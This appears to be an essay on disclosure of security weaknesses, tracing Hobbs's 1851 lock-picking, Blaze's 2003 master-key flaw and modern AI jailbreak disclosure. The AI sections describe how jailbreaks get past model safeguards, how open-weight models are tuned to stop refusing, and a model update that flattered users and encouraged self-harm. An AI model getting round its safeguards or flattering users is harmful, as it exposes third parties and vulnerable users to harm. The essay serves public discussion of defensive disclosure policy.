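# Publishing Security Weaknesses: From the Lock Controversy of 1851 to AI Jailbreaks

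## What a lock weakness, a software flaw and a jailbreak have in common

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone defeat the protection of a lock, a computer program or an AI model. An exploit is a working method or piece of code for doing so, and vulnerability disclosure means telling others about the weakness. For more than 170 years people have argued over whether disclosure protects the public or helps criminals. The argument intensified in London in 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked English locks that were considered highly secure. It returned in 2003 over master keys, and it shaped the rules researchers follow when reporting software flaws. It now extends to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

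### Three protections and how they fail

A pin tumbler lock, one of the most common kinds of door lock, holds its cylinder in place with a row of spring-loaded pins of different lengths. The right key moves every pin to the one position that lets the cylinder turn. Anyone who can get the pins to that position can open the lock, with or without the key, and defeating a lock usually means opening it without the key.

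A lock can also fail by opening to someone who holds the wrong key. Offices, schools and apartment blocks often use master-keyed systems, in which each lock opens to its own key and to a master key that fits many or all of the locks. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, warned that anyone with access to one such lock and its key could make the master key for the whole system, with little skill and without leaving evidence. He explained in his essay *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) that he had wanted to see whether code-breaking methods would work on things that contain no computer, and he called the result "privilege escalation", a software term for turning a little access into a lot.

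Software fails in much the same way. CERT/CC, a US centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Implicit policies matter because a program does what its code directs, and hardly any owner writes down everything it must never do. If the code lets one customer read another's records, that is a vulnerability even if no written rule forbade it.

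The developer of an AI model trains it to refuse certain requests, and may add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak gets past these safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it as wrapping a forbidden request in additional content so that the system answers anyway. This can be done without a password or any change to the code.

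A door is either open or shut, but a model learns from examples where the line falls between what it should and should not answer. CNAS points out that no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some part of that line will always be open to attack. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. (Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, after a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak.) The company therefore sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Some jailbreaks get only into that band, so they defeat a safeguard but give an attacker almost nothing.

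A lock weakness, a software flaw and a jailbreak all exist before anyone discloses them. Blaze complained that a few people had confused his reporting of the flaw with causing it. Disclosing any of the three also releases information, which is as useful to a burglar who wants to open the old lock as to an owner who wants a better one.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get one specific harmful behaviour out of a model, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of them. CNAS defines a universal jailbreak slightly differently, as added text that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields such as hacking and chemical weapons. Under either definition, a universal jailbreak is closer to a master key, while a narrow one is like a pick that opens one door.

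In practice, testers decide what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a system of classifiers. To count as universal, a single attack had to draw answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions, in detail comparable to what a model without defences would give. None did, but an attack that drew seven good answers would also have failed, so the result is compatible with a fair amount of leakage. CNAS notes that narrower jailbreaks did turn up.

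Universality describes the range of requests a technique works on. The number of models it works on is a separate property, and an important one for disclosure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) discusses universal jailbreaks that also carry over from one developer's models to another's. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release.

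### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change its safeguards for everyone at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. It restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have replaced every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The fault in GPT-4o was not a jailbreak, but a developer would face the same limit when fixing a jailbreak in an open-weight model.

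Locks and ordinary software fall between these two. Owners of a weak lock have to pay to replace it on every door. A software maker can write one patch for all its customers, though the customers have to install it.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that came with it, or train it further until it stops refusing requests. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to stop them refusing. Someone determined to misuse such a model may not need a jailbreak. Weaknesses in open models can still matter to hosted ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes the search harder.

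### Who a disclosure affects

The finder is the person or group that discovers the weakness. Finders may want credit, money or simply a repair. Some makers run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Some bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids finders to reveal what they found. Finders also run risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, which is why researchers ask for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

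The maker can correct the design, but loses money and reputation by doing so. The users depend on the product but often did not choose it. A tenant relies on locks that a landlord bought, and Blaze noted that people usually can't tell from the outside whether a lock belongs to a master-keyed system. CERT/CC uses a separate term, "deployer", for whoever must install the fix. Some attackers already know about the weakness, while others would learn of it from the disclosure.

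Other makers' products may have the same flaw. *Bumping locks* (Wels and Gonggrijp, 2005) lists on its title page eight makes of lock vulnerable to the same technique. Software makers often build products from other companies' components and inherit any flaws in them. A finder who tells only one maker leaves the others' customers unprotected, but telling them all makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC warns that this risk grows with every added party and every week the flaw is kept secret.

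Jailbreaks differ from lock weaknesses in that a model's safeguards restrain its user to protect other people, who may never have used the model, whereas a lock protects its owner. A householder who reads that a lock is weak can buy a better one, but someone at risk from a cyberattack written with a jailbroken model's help cannot buy better safeguards for somebody else's model. Fixing a jailbreak can also inconvenience honest users. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique reported against Fable 5, the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

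### Five levels of detail

A publication about a security weakness can stop at any of five levels, though people often talk as if the finder either published or kept quiet. The disclosure of bumping, a way of opening pin tumbler locks with a specially cut key and a knock, went through all five.

1. **That a flaw exists.** In 2006 a Dutch consumer organisation, working with the police and a lock-picking club, tested locks from about seventy makers and reported that most opened without difficulty. The test features in Security Laboratories' *ALOA Response* (2020), a reply to the American locksmiths' association. A reader who knows only this much can ask a locksmith for something better.
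2. **What kind it is.** The weakness lies in the pin tumbler design and is not a slip by one manufacturer. With that, owners can work out whether their own locks are likely to have it.
3. **How the method works.** Wels and Gonggrijp described the technique in a paper that anyone could download, and stated that a relatively untrained person could use it.
4. **A working example.** According to Locksmith Ledger's *Key Bumping Makes the News*, an online video shows an 11-year-old girl opening a lock of the Kwikset brand after hitting the key only twice. The magazine suspected that this particular lock had an unusually easy combination, which is a fair reminder that a demonstration proves something about one target.
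5. **A ready-made tool.** Sellers offered bump keys already cut. The buyer did not have to understand anything.

Someone can favour one level and oppose the next. Security Laboratories called full disclosure the best policy and wanted the public to know how easily a given lock opens, but in the same text proposed banning the sale of pre-cut bump keys across state lines. The audience can also vary. Blaze first circulated his findings quietly among lock, police and security specialists. He then put a public warning and the full research paper on the web, but a video of the attack remained available only to qualified security professionals.

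Even the lowest level carries some risk. CERT/CC cautions that publicizing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives.

The distance between steps varies by field. Someone who watches a video of a lock opening still has to get hold of a key and practise, but a reader can copy the code of a working software exploit, and a working jailbreak may be a paragraph of text to paste. For jailbreaks, the fourth level is therefore close to the fifth, so CNAS treats a published prompt as spreading further than a published technique. However, some jailbreaks take skilled prompting and many retries even for someone who has the instructions.

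### Four positions and two questions

In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd argued for publishing weaknesses because dishonest people are the first to use them and honest people suffer by not knowing about them. The Associated Locksmiths of America said in a 2006 press release (reprinted by Security Laboratories) that publicity about lock bumping would chiefly interest would-be burglars and that worried customers should consult a certified locksmith, which in effect keeps the knowledge within the trade. CERT/CC favours coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first, keeps silent for an agreed period (the embargo) while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. Others want a different rule for AI because they doubt that habits formed on software suit models that could do great harm if misused and whose flaws may be slow to repair,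 or impossible to repair in downloaded copies.

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether customers have a right to know how weak their locks are, but most of it is about two questions of fact.

All three raise the question of what publication gives attackers. Blaze reported that people had found internet postings up to 15 years old that described how to make master keys, and if attackers already have the method, a paper about it adds little. The locksmiths' association acknowledged that its members had known of bumping for 75 years, but maintained that most burglars had not used it. Both claims can be true, of different attackers. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks accounts for both. A technique that is already public gets the highest mark for discoverability, but a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets an overall score of zero.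 The value of secrecy also depends on how often someone else independently finds the same vulnerability, which is called rediscovery. The more often this happens, the sooner secrecy stops helping.

The other question is whether publication leads to repairs. By Blaze's account, the lock industry had known about the master-key flaw for over half a century without warning its customers, and designs that resisted it disappeared from the market because buyers had no reason to ask for them. This is a strong argument against silence, but it does not show that publicity would have worked better. Blaze himself conceded in his warning that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the developer of a hosted model can usually fix a jailbreak after learning of it, which would make a private report worth sending.

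A person's answers to these two questions largely determine which rule they will prefer. Anyone who thinks that attackers already know about a weakness, and that makers fix it only under public pressure, will take a position close to Hobbs's. If attackers learn mainly from publication and makers act on private reports, it makes sense to tell the maker first. The choice is harder when publication teaches attackers about a weakness that can't be repaired. Open-weight models seem to fit that description, although an attacker who can remove a model's safeguards may gain little from a published jailbreak.

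## The case for publicity: the lock controversy of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to promote a bank lock that his employer, the New York firm Day & Newell, was showing at the Great Exhibition, the international display of manufactures in Hyde Park. He promoted it by picking British locks. At the exhibition, he told a party of scientific men that anyone with the right method could easily pick every lock yet made in Britain, then opened a Chubb lock in front of them in a few minutes. By September he had also picked the Bramah padlock, the most famous lock in the country. The book that resulted from the controversy contains the best-known argument for publishing security weaknesses.

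### Why people trusted the two locks

Most British doors had warded locks, in which fixed obstacles stop any key without matching slots. A thief could take a wax impression of the obstacles and file a key to fit, or reach past them with a hooked pick. Bramah and Chubb sold more expensive locks with moving parts that the key had to move into exact positions.

Chubb's detector lock, which dated from 1818, had six flat levers called tumblers. The key lifted each one to its own height, and the bolt could slide only when all six were correctly raised. If a picker lifted one too high, a spring caught it and jammed the lock, so the owner would notice the attempt the next time they used the true key. A convict locksmith on a prison ship at Portsmouth was promised a free pardon and £100 if he could pick one of these locks. He had tools and a second lock to study, but he gave up after two or three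 months.

The key to a Bramah lock was a small tube that pushed a ring of metal slides inwards, each to its own depth. When the notches in all the slides lined up with a fixed plate, the barrel could turn. Joseph Bramah calculated that twelve slides allowed 479,001,600 arrangements. For decades his firm kept a padlock with eighteen slides in its Piccadilly window, beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it.

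Numbers like these measure a lock's security only if a thief has to guess the whole arrangement at once. Hobbs did not have to, because he used what contemporaries called the tentative method. The picker keeps a steady force on the mechanism, as if to open it. Because no lock is perfectly made, one moving part takes more of the strain than the rest and feels stiff. The picker shifts that part until it comes free, then looks for the next stiff one. Suppose a key has six steps of known lengths in an unknown order. There are 720 possible orders, but someone who can settle one step at a time needs at most 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 trials. Extra parts still make such a lock slower to pick, but each one adds to the number of trials instead of multiplying it.

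### Twenty-five minutes and fifty-one hours

Some people who had missed the demonstration at the Exhibition doubted that it was fair, so on 21 July Hobbs wrote to Chubb's firm that he would try to pick another of its locks the next day, on the iron door of a strong-room in Westminster. Nobody from the firm came. Eleven witnesses signed a letter stating that Hobbs, who had permission to examine only the keyhole beforehand, opened the lock within 25 minutes. At their request he locked it again with his instruments in seven minutes, and he did no damage. (In some retellings, including one by the technology site Gizmodo, the seven minutes wrongly become a second picking.) Chubb's defenders objected that this was an ordinary lock and not one made for a challenge. Hobbs and Dodd replied that somebody had thought it good enough to guard valuable papers, which seems a sufficient answer.

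The Bramah trial was more formal. Its three arbitrators were the engineer George Rennie, Professor Edward Cowper of King's College London, and a Dr Black of Kentucky. They had the padlock enclosed in wood so that Hobbs could work only through the keyhole. He had thirty days to work alone in an upstairs room at Bramah's shop. The key stayed under seal throughout, and an iron band covered the keyhole whenever he was away.

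Hobbs started on 24 July. On his fifth visit he had every slide in place when the tool for turning the barrel slipped, and he had to make a stronger one. Work also stopped while the two sides argued about inspection. On 23 August he showed the arbitrators the open padlock, after 51 hours of work spread over sixteen days. A week later they tried the real key, found that it still worked, and concluded that he had not damaged the lock. They awarded him the 200 guineas.

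Bramah's firm paid under protest. It complained that nobody had watched Hobbs at work and that the arbitrators had not tried the key at once, which left him time to repair any damage. He had also screwed a fixture to the surrounding wood, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door without being discovered. When the firm took the padlock apart, it found iron slides that should have been steel, a keyhole three times too large, and a barrel about half the proper length.

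Some of this is fair, since the padlock was about forty years old and few burglars have sixteen undisturbed days to work on a lock. But the firm had chosen this padlock to advertise its security. Hobbs and Dodd also doubted that better workmanship would protect a lock of the same design from the same method. The firm put an improved lock in the window with a new offer of 200 guineas. According to the *Treatise*, it withdrew the challenge after somebody applied. A later edition prints the firm's denial, which blamed the removal on a stream of "impertinent applications of men and boys" that interfered with business.

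### Who wrote the *Treatise*

Writers commonly credit the *Rudimentary Treatise* to Hobbs, as Kastner does in *National Insecurity* (2006), an essay on the controversy. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) credits Charles Tomlinson instead. The preface describes a joint effort. In August 1852 Tomlinson, who was editing an encyclopaedia, asked Cowper whether it was wise to explain the defects of English locks to general readers. Cowper, who had helped to award Hobbs the prize a year earlier, strongly favoured doing so and introduced the two men. Hobbs supplied papers, George Dodd put them together and searched for more, Tomlinson revised and edited the result, and Hobbs checked each sheet from the printer. The preface does not state which of them wrote the passage on publicity.

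Hobbs's part in the book matters because he had by then opened a lock business in London, and the book describes his products favourably. Tomlinson wrote that he had no partisan feeling. Before publication, he had the publisher ask Bramah's and Chubb's firms by letter what improvements they had made since the Exhibition, and the book includes both replies in full. Bramah's list of the old padlock's faults comes mostly from his firm's reply.

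This gave the makers a chance to answer, but the method was already public, so it was not the advance warning that software researchers now give. Paul Hodge, later one of the eleven witnesses at Westminster, had described the method to a meeting of mechanical engineers on 30 June 1851, about three weeks before Hobbs opened the strong-room.

### The argument and the milk

The *Treatise* opposes the view that anyone who discusses how to defeat locks puts "a premium" on dishonesty by teaching it. In July 1851, *The Times* worried that the taste for lock-picking would spread to people nobody wanted to become skilled at it. Some reporters withheld the details. One, quoted by Gizmodo, would not describe Hobbs's tools "for obvious reasons".

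Hobbs and Dodd called this view a fallacy. They argued that criminals already know far more about their trade than a book could teach them. If a lock is weaker than people think, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit the weakness, so silence leaves only honest owners ignorant, and they suffer for it. Hobbs and Dodd also argued that open discussion makes people curious, which leads to invention, and that the good publicity does will far outweigh any harm.

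The *Treatise* compares publishing the weaknesses of locks with reporting how dealers adulterated London's milk. Timid people complained that the milk reports would teach the trick, but milkmen already knew it, whether or not they practised it, and customers learned to look more carefully at what they bought. The *Treatise* makes the same point about bread, tea, wine and cheap silk.

The comparison with watered milk is weaker than it looks, because the seller who waters milk already knows the product well, while a person who wants to pick a lock usually doesn't know how it is made and may well not know how to pick it. A closer parallel would be a newspaper report that explained how to spoil the milk on other people's doorsteps. Hobbs and Dodd partly conceded this when they wrote that a lock-maker could scarcely be dishonest in intention.

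### Whether criminals already knew

The claim that thieves have nothing to learn was already old in 1853. In a work of 1767 that the *Treatise* quotes, the French naturalist Réaumur asked whether his account of lock-picking would teach thieves, and answered that they knew the art better than he did.

There is some evidence that people knew of the tentative method before Hobbs arrived. Decades earlier, someone had advertised in the newspapers that they could open Bramah locks for owners who had lost their keys. An article in the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years before the Exhibition. But it doesn't follow that burglars had read the article or could do what the advertiser did. A writer in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1852 thought it fortunate that very few people had known of the article, but added that Hobbs had now taught the method to every lock-picker in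 England with the tools and dexterity to use it. The convict at Portsmouth, who was notorious for picking locks, had failed completely. In *The spectacle of security*, a study based mainly on the Chubb company's archive, the historian David Churchill (2015) found that British experts seem to have believed for decades that wax impressions and skeleton picks were the only workable methods. It is therefore doubtful that criminals already knew how to pick the best locks.

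Even so, thieves seem to have gained little from the lesson. Churchill found no sign that criminal lock-picking improved to match the skill shown in the contests. The safe-maker George Price made numerous enquiries in the 1850s but could not find one thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved picking. The thieves who stole bullion from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 opened Chubb locks, but used copied keys.

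This evidence has weaknesses. Price sold locks and safes himself. A skilled picker also leaves a lock undamaged, so some owners may have blamed a dishonest servant with a key. But only a great many undetected pickings would reverse the conclusion. Publicity probably did little harm because burglars had easier ways in. That reason differs from the one in the *Treatise*, and it may not apply elsewhere.

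### What honest owners needed to know

The argument is strongest when made on behalf of the buyer. As Churchill points out, nobody could tell before paying whether a lock would work as promised. Buyers could watch a steam engine run on a stand, but they couldn't see how secure a lock was until somebody attacked it. They had to rely on the makers' claims, which were wrong.

Discussion among experts had not corrected the belief that these locks were secure. At a meeting of the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1850, a Mr Farey described a tool that would feel for the slides of a Bramah lock one at a time, but he dismissed the danger because the method relied on small inaccuracies that he thought Bramah's workmanship ruled out. Hodge told the same meeting that he had seen people in America take impressions from close imitations of Chubb's lock, and he had no doubt that a real one could be opened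 too. Chubb, Farey and two others did not believe him. A year later Hobbs opened locks of both makes. His demonstrations corrected the belief when description alone had not, which explains why people who find flaws so often want to show a working attack.

An owner needs to know that a lock can be opened, and perhaps what kind of lock has the fault. The *Treatise* also explains the method, with drawings of the instrument. Owners do not need that much detail, so the better justification for publishing it is that other locksmiths must understand an attack before they can design against it.

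Even this book left out a method of attack. A footnote on a new lock by Edmund Beckett Denison says that a very dexterous thief with occasional access to the open lock might manage to make a false key, by a method that "it is not advisable to publish". Denison had a remedy, which he offered to explain privately to any manufacturer who wanted to produce the lock.

Joseph Bramah had set a stricter condition for disclosure some sixty years earlier. He announced that people could not safely depend on any lock in general use, but wrote that "nothing but the discovery of an infallible remedy would justify my disclosing" it. His remedy was the lock he was selling. The condition still addresses a problem that the *Treatise* passes over. A customer who reads about bad milk can refuse the next pint, but the owner of a bad lock remains exposed until a better one exists and is installed.

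### Whether discussion led to better locks

Bramah's own firm is the best example of publicity leading to a repair. The newspaper advertisement from the man who could open its locks threatened sales. Within days or weeks Russell, an employee, had devised false notches, shallow cuts in the slides that misled a picker without letting the barrel turn. They cost nothing to add. (Kastner names Russell as the man who picked the locks, but the account in the *Treatise* credits him with the repair.) The encyclopaedia writer who told the story thought the improved lock perfectly secure. Hobbs later opened a padlock that had false notches, though they made it harder to pick, so the repair had delayed lock-pickers rather than stopped them.

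New designs also followed the contests of 1851. Chubb introduced three, and applications for lock patents rose during the 1850s, although a change in patent law in 1852 accounts for some of the increase. Hobbs and Dodd were unimpressed by most of the new designs. They traced the main features of one "patent defiance lock" to earlier patents, and pointed out that in 1833 another maker had already combined the two guards found in Chubb's first new lock. Hobbs took three minutes to pick one lock that won a medal and ten guineas from the Society of Arts.

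Hobbs profited from such verdicts, but others reached similar ones. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856), described watching Hobbs open an "improved patent lock" in a few minutes, and advised Chubb to improve his patent soon. Churchill surveyed summaries of the patents and judged that the changes made to stop Hobbs's method adapted existing safeguards and introduced no better principle.

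Price copied the diagrams of the picking instrument into his own book. He argued in it that progress would come faster if competitors shared what they knew, according to The Victorian Web's *A Gazetteer of Lock and Key Makers*. Some bankers called the book "The Burglars' Bible".

### What the contests proved

The contests were a form of advertising. Churchill explains that customers had learned to distrust printed claims, and that an attack by a skilled rival looked like an honest test. Little-known makers had the most to gain from attacking a famous maker's lock. Established firms took part to protect their reputations, as Chubb had done in the 1830s to answer rumours that local locksmiths had opened its detector lock. This doesn't make Hobbs's results false, but the people who chose the targets, set the terms and reported the outcome usually had something to sell.

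It also meant that almost every result led to a quarrel. In 1854 John Goater, Chubb's foreman, publicly picked one of Hobbs's locks, and parts of the press celebrated a victory for John Bull over "Yankeedom". Hobbs replied that he had already publicly acknowledged and corrected the flaw in that design, and that the lock was a cheap one for drawers and tills, not his bank lock. Churchill thinks this reply was well founded, but most commentators ignored it.

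But as a defence it closely resembles the one Bramah's firm had used against Hobbs, which was that the lock was an inferior example and current ones were better. Both replies protect the maker's reputation but don't help a shopkeeper who already has the faulty lock on the till and may never have heard of the correction.

Goater later picked a lock by Michael Parnell before a crowd at the Crystal Palace, by then rebuilt at Sydenham. Parnell said that someone must have tampered with the lock, sued Goater for libel and won.

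People disputed even the meaning of "picking". A locksmith named Jeremiah Smith copied the key to a small Day & Newell lock. The key had six pieces that the owner could rearrange. After someone else had changed their order and locked the lock, Smith tried one order after another and opened it in just under seven hours. Hobbs insisted that this was not picking, and by the usual definition he was right, but a burglar who had borrowed the key for a few minutes could have used the same method.

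When a lock survived a picking contest, it showed only that the contestants could not open it, which was less than makers claimed. A locksmith named Garbutt spent thirty days on Day & Newell's bank lock in the autumn of 1851 and returned it unopened. The American locksmith Linus Yale later picked that model, reportedly with only a wooden stick, according to Kastner.

The conditions also differed from those of a burglary, which made the test harsher in one way and more lenient in another. Hobbs had far more time with the Bramah padlock than a thief would get, so a lock could fail the test and still be good enough for a shop. The jury at the Great Exhibition made this point when it declined to rank the locks. But the rules forbade force, and Denison remarked that a lock that defied "polite lock-picking" was of little use if a thief could tear out its insides.

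### Whether the good outweighed the harm

Hobbs and Dodd offered no measurements for their claim that the good would far outweigh any harm, and historians can supply only a few. Lock-makers did not suffer much. Chubb's sales hardly changed immediately after 1851, then roughly doubled over the following decade, when the economy was generally prosperous. Churchill thinks the contests helped lock-makers by making old locks seem obsolete, so that owners bought new ones when thieves had made little progress in picking the old. The benefit to customers is less clear.

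Lock-makers had encouraged such fears long before Hobbs arrived. *Security and Visions of the Criminal* (Churchill, 2016) describes how their advertisements dwelt on ingenious, scientific burglars because such burglars made expensive locks seem necessary. Churchill also warns that much of this history relies on scrapbooks whose contents were chosen by Chubb's staff.

The contests changed what people expected of a lock. Before 1851 many had thought the Chubb and Bramah locks would never be picked. Edwin Cotterill, a rival maker, still thought this of his own lock, which Hobbs had failed to open within a 24-hour limit in 1854. Hobbs replied in 1859 that every product needed rigorous public testing to make sure it could still stop the burglars of the day. On this view, a successful attack is normal for a product and need not disgrace its maker. Software companies eventually took much the same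 view.

Publicity also had a drawback that neither side in 1851 seems to have foreseen. Makers improved what the contests tested, and the early contests tested only whether a patient man could open a lock through its keyhole. In 1865 burglars broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London. They opened its Milner safe without attacking the lock, by hammering metal wedges into the frame and wrenching the door open. Churchill concludes that the contests had kept the industry preoccupied with locks and led it to neglect the design of safes, and suggests that they may have held back more useful improvements. Within a few years the lock-picking contests had nearly disappeared, and exhibitors were attacking each other's safes with wedges, drills and sledgehammers.

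## The case for keeping weaknesses within the trade: locksmiths and master keys

Locksmiths did not stay as open as they had been in the 1850s. In 1953 Clyde Lentz and Bill Kenton, who wrote the standard textbook on opening safe locks, asked readers to guard its contents from "undesirables" and to destroy the book once they had mastered the art. Blaze recounts their request in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, a web page he wrote in 2003, when locksmiths were furious with him for publishing the master-key flaw. The locksmiths favored trade secrecy, meaning that professionals share a weakness among themselves and keep it from the public.

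### From one key to every door

Most master-keyed locks are pin tumbler locks with extra cuts in the pins. An extra cut gives a pin a second height at which it lets the cylinder turn, so the lock opens with either the tenant's key or the master. Maintenance staff and firefighters can then open doors throughout a large building with a single key.

The weakness is that the pins work independently, so someone who already has a working key can find the master key one position at a time. If a key has five positions, each cut to one of seven depths, there are 7⁵, or 16,807, possible keys. But the person's own key accounts for one depth at each position, which leaves at most six to try, or 30 across all five positions. Hobbs had reduced the work of picking in the same way, though his method, unlike Blaze's, needed a trained hand.

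Blaze explained in *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), the research paper behind his public warning, that one of the first things a cryptographer asks about a new system is whether someone can test part of the key separately from the rest. He tried the method on ten master-keyed systems from five manufacturers, at educational and commercial sites whose managers had agreed. It produced the master key every time, usually within minutes. He acknowledged that the sample was small, but the systems were ordinary installations. Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police forces, gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a master key in 15 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Now everybody knows* (2003).

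Blaze was unsure whom to warn. Finders of software flaws usually told the maker and waited for a fix, but Blaze could not simply do the same because thousands of companies made lock systems (Robinson, 2003, *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack*). He sent a draft to colleagues for review, and somebody leaked it onto the internet. AT&T alerted police forces across the United States. By then a *New York Times* reporter had heard about the work, and on 23 January 2003 the newspaper printed his article, *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003).

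### "Everyone knew", and it was too dangerous to publish

Dozens of angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze or called him. Most of the letter-writers told him that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not work. Some two decades later, Blaze recalled in a social media thread that he had received death threats and that locksmiths had published his personal details. *The National Locksmith*, a trade magazine, ran guest editorials denouncing him month after month. Billy Edwards, who had written a book on master keying, wrote one of them and refused to shake Blaze's hand when they met at a trade show a couple of years later.

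The two main complaints, that everyone already knew the technique and that publishing it was dangerous, are easier to reconcile than Blaze thought. "Everyone" meant locksmiths, and the danger was that other people would learn it. Lloyd Seliber, the head instructor of master-key classes at the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that the technique was not new and that he taught it himself, under the name "decoding". Tobias replied that security managers didn't know about it. Both were probably right. Locksmiths' journals had mentioned versions of the method in passing, but usually as a way to replace a lost master key and not as a risk to the building.

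Many people already knew the technique, however. Seliber told the Associated Press that about 20,000 people a year learned it in training from lock companies, the military and the police. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* that every locksmith who had taken the national association's master-keying course knew it. At the trade's annual convention in Las Vegas, he and his colleagues had used a related method to work out their hotel's master key from four or five room keys. He explained that a locksmith who showed hotel managers how insecure their locks were might win the contract to replace them, so a few customers did hear about the problem.

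The magazine Locksmith Ledger, in *The Case Against Master Keying* (2003), also told its readers that the industry had long known of the shortcut. It found it "disturbing" that AT&T might publicize the shortcut when fear of terrorism was already making customers nervous. The article nevertheless explained the method with a worked example, and advised locksmiths who did not sell high-security locks to start stocking them, because building owners would soon be asking for advice.

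### The locksmiths' argument

The fullest statement of the case for secrecy predates Blaze's paper. Schaffer (2001) made it in *alt.locksmithing answers to Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written for an online discussion group on locksmithing. Schaffer accepts that software experts generally regard secrecy about flaws as misguided, but argues that locks are different because hundreds of thousands of people may own a flawed lock and never hear that the flaw is public. Those who do hear must buy a new lock and have it fitted, because the manufacturer is unlikely to replace it for free, and many cannot afford to. Schaffer also argues that people who break into computers may be skilled and determined and can work from far away, whereas most people who attack a door are neither and have to stand in front of it. Even a flawed lock therefore gives adequate protection against them.

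Blaze later conceded that keeping quiet for such reasons had "kind of worked" for about a hundred years.

Other defenders of the trade thought the flaw unimportant. Len Sassaman, who debated Blaze's paper on a cryptography mailing list, argued in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* (2003) that the lock is very rarely the easiest way in. He had once tested a Silicon Valley company's building, which had a magnetically sealed front door, a hand scanner on one inner door, electronic access on another and fairly secure locks. He got inside with a coat hanger, a credit card and a penknife. He concluded that an owner who needs real security should hire a specialist, who will know about key decoding as well as other threats. Sassaman reported that physical security professionals generally believed users are not the best judges of the threats they face, and thought it contemptible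 to press expensive locks on people who did not need them.

In Windle's *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, an article for building managers, Seliber argued that owners should worry far more about someone borrowing a master key and having it copied than about Blaze's method. Seliber said the only way to prevent such copying was to control the supply of blank keys, which would also hinder Blaze's method. Clyde Roberson of Medeco, which makes high-security locks, added that an attacker needed some locksmithing knowledge and that better locks made the job harder.

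Secrecy also depended on the character of the people who shared it. Schaffer's FAQ describes a tradition in which apprentices learned how to defeat locks and were supposed to have the integrity not to abuse the knowledge. Experienced members of the group would explain to anyone how locks work, but few would tell a stranger how to open a particular one without evidence that the request was legitimate. This is an attractive feature of trade secrecy, because someone who knows the subject can judge each request. (In practice the group was less strict than this suggests, since the same FAQ directs readers to a well-known lock-picking guide.)

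The locksmiths were afraid of readers who would try to decode keys themselves, and nobody can screen the readers of a newspaper. In murakami's thread *Matt Blaze's paper on master key copying*, on the forum of the hacker conference Defcon, one member who had read the *Times* article announced a plan to decode some keys from school and work, though this may have been an empty boast.

### Blaze's reply

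On the mailing list, Blaze called the affair a perfect example of the "complete failure" of keeping vulnerabilities secret. Locksmiths, criminals and curious students had been discovering the method for a hundred years, which he considered plenty of time to fix the weakness. He argued that the trade had left customers without a warning and let resistant designs fail in the market. It had also passed the method on as folklore instead of writing it down properly, he said, so nobody had developed better approaches to master keying. He also pointed out that computer security people had taken the idea of publishing weaknesses from locksmiths, through the 1853 *Treatise*.

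Blaze told Schwartz that someone who finds a weakness can't know whether criminals already know about it, so publishing puts honest people and criminals on an equal footing. There is decent evidence that some outsiders, namely students, had found the master-key method. Blaze told Robinson that whenever he described it to a group of academic computer scientists, one of them would say that this was how they had got a master key to their college dormitory. But such people were much more likely than most to work it out for themselves.

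The evidence about burglars is thinner. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2003) cited a thief who made a master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole the jewels inside. Blaze had come across a similar story, but admitted that he did not know whether the thief had used this exact method. Schneier's better argument was that many customers might have decided against master keying if they had known how easily somebody could make a master key, even if no safer lock had existed.

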